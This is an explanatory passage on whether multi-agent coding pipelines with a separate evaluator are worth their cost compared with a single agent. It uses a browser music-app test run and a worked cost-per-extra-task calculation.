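In its test, the simplified pipeline took about 4 hours and $124 to build a music production program that runs in the browser. The generator worked for over two hours without a break. The evaluator then reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no controls. In the next round, it found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. The application looked finished, but the generator had missed these central features. The evaluator could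 operate the program but couldn't hear it, so it was little help with the music, which was poor.

All of this evidence comes from single runs judged by Rajasekaran, who designed the pipeline. Rajasekaran had also tuned the evaluator to share the same taste, so it isn't surprising that the designer liked what it approved. The keyboard controls were objectively broken, but one failed run can't show how often a single agent would fail. The single agent also stopped after spending $9. With the remaining $191, it could have made 21 more attempts, or spent hours playing its own game and fixing what didn't work. Similar extra checking helped the single Codex agent on the atlas task.

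### Working out whether the extra spending pays

The useful figure is the cost of each additional task solved. Suppose a single agent attempts 100 tasks at $1 each and solves 60, while a pipeline attempts the same tasks at $3 each and solves 65. The pipeline costs $200 more and solves five more tasks, or $40 for each extra one. That is worth paying if a programmer would need a day to fix each failure, but not if someone can just rerun the task.

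The comparison should also include the cheapest alternative, which is rerunning the single agent on the tasks it failed. If a test shows which 40 tasks those are, the rerun costs $40. The agent needs to solve only six of them, at less than $7 each, to beat the pipeline.

Failed runs can be repeated only if something detects the failures, and this is the best reason to use a separate evaluator. The single agent's game maker would have been released with controls that didn't work because nothing in the agent's run required it to play the game. An evaluator that plays the game adds that missing test. If a broken release is expensive, the evaluator might be worth far more than its effect on the success rate suggests. An evaluator that only reads the code adds another opinion, with its own false alarms.

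Whether extra agents are worth the money also depends on the model. Rajasekaran's three agents were worth $200 on Opus 4.5, but some parts of that setup were a waste of money one model later, much as the break-even formula for review loops would predict for a stronger coder. A developer who adopts a new model can repeat Rajasekaran's test by removing one agent at a time and comparing the results on familiar tasks, preferably with several runs of each version.
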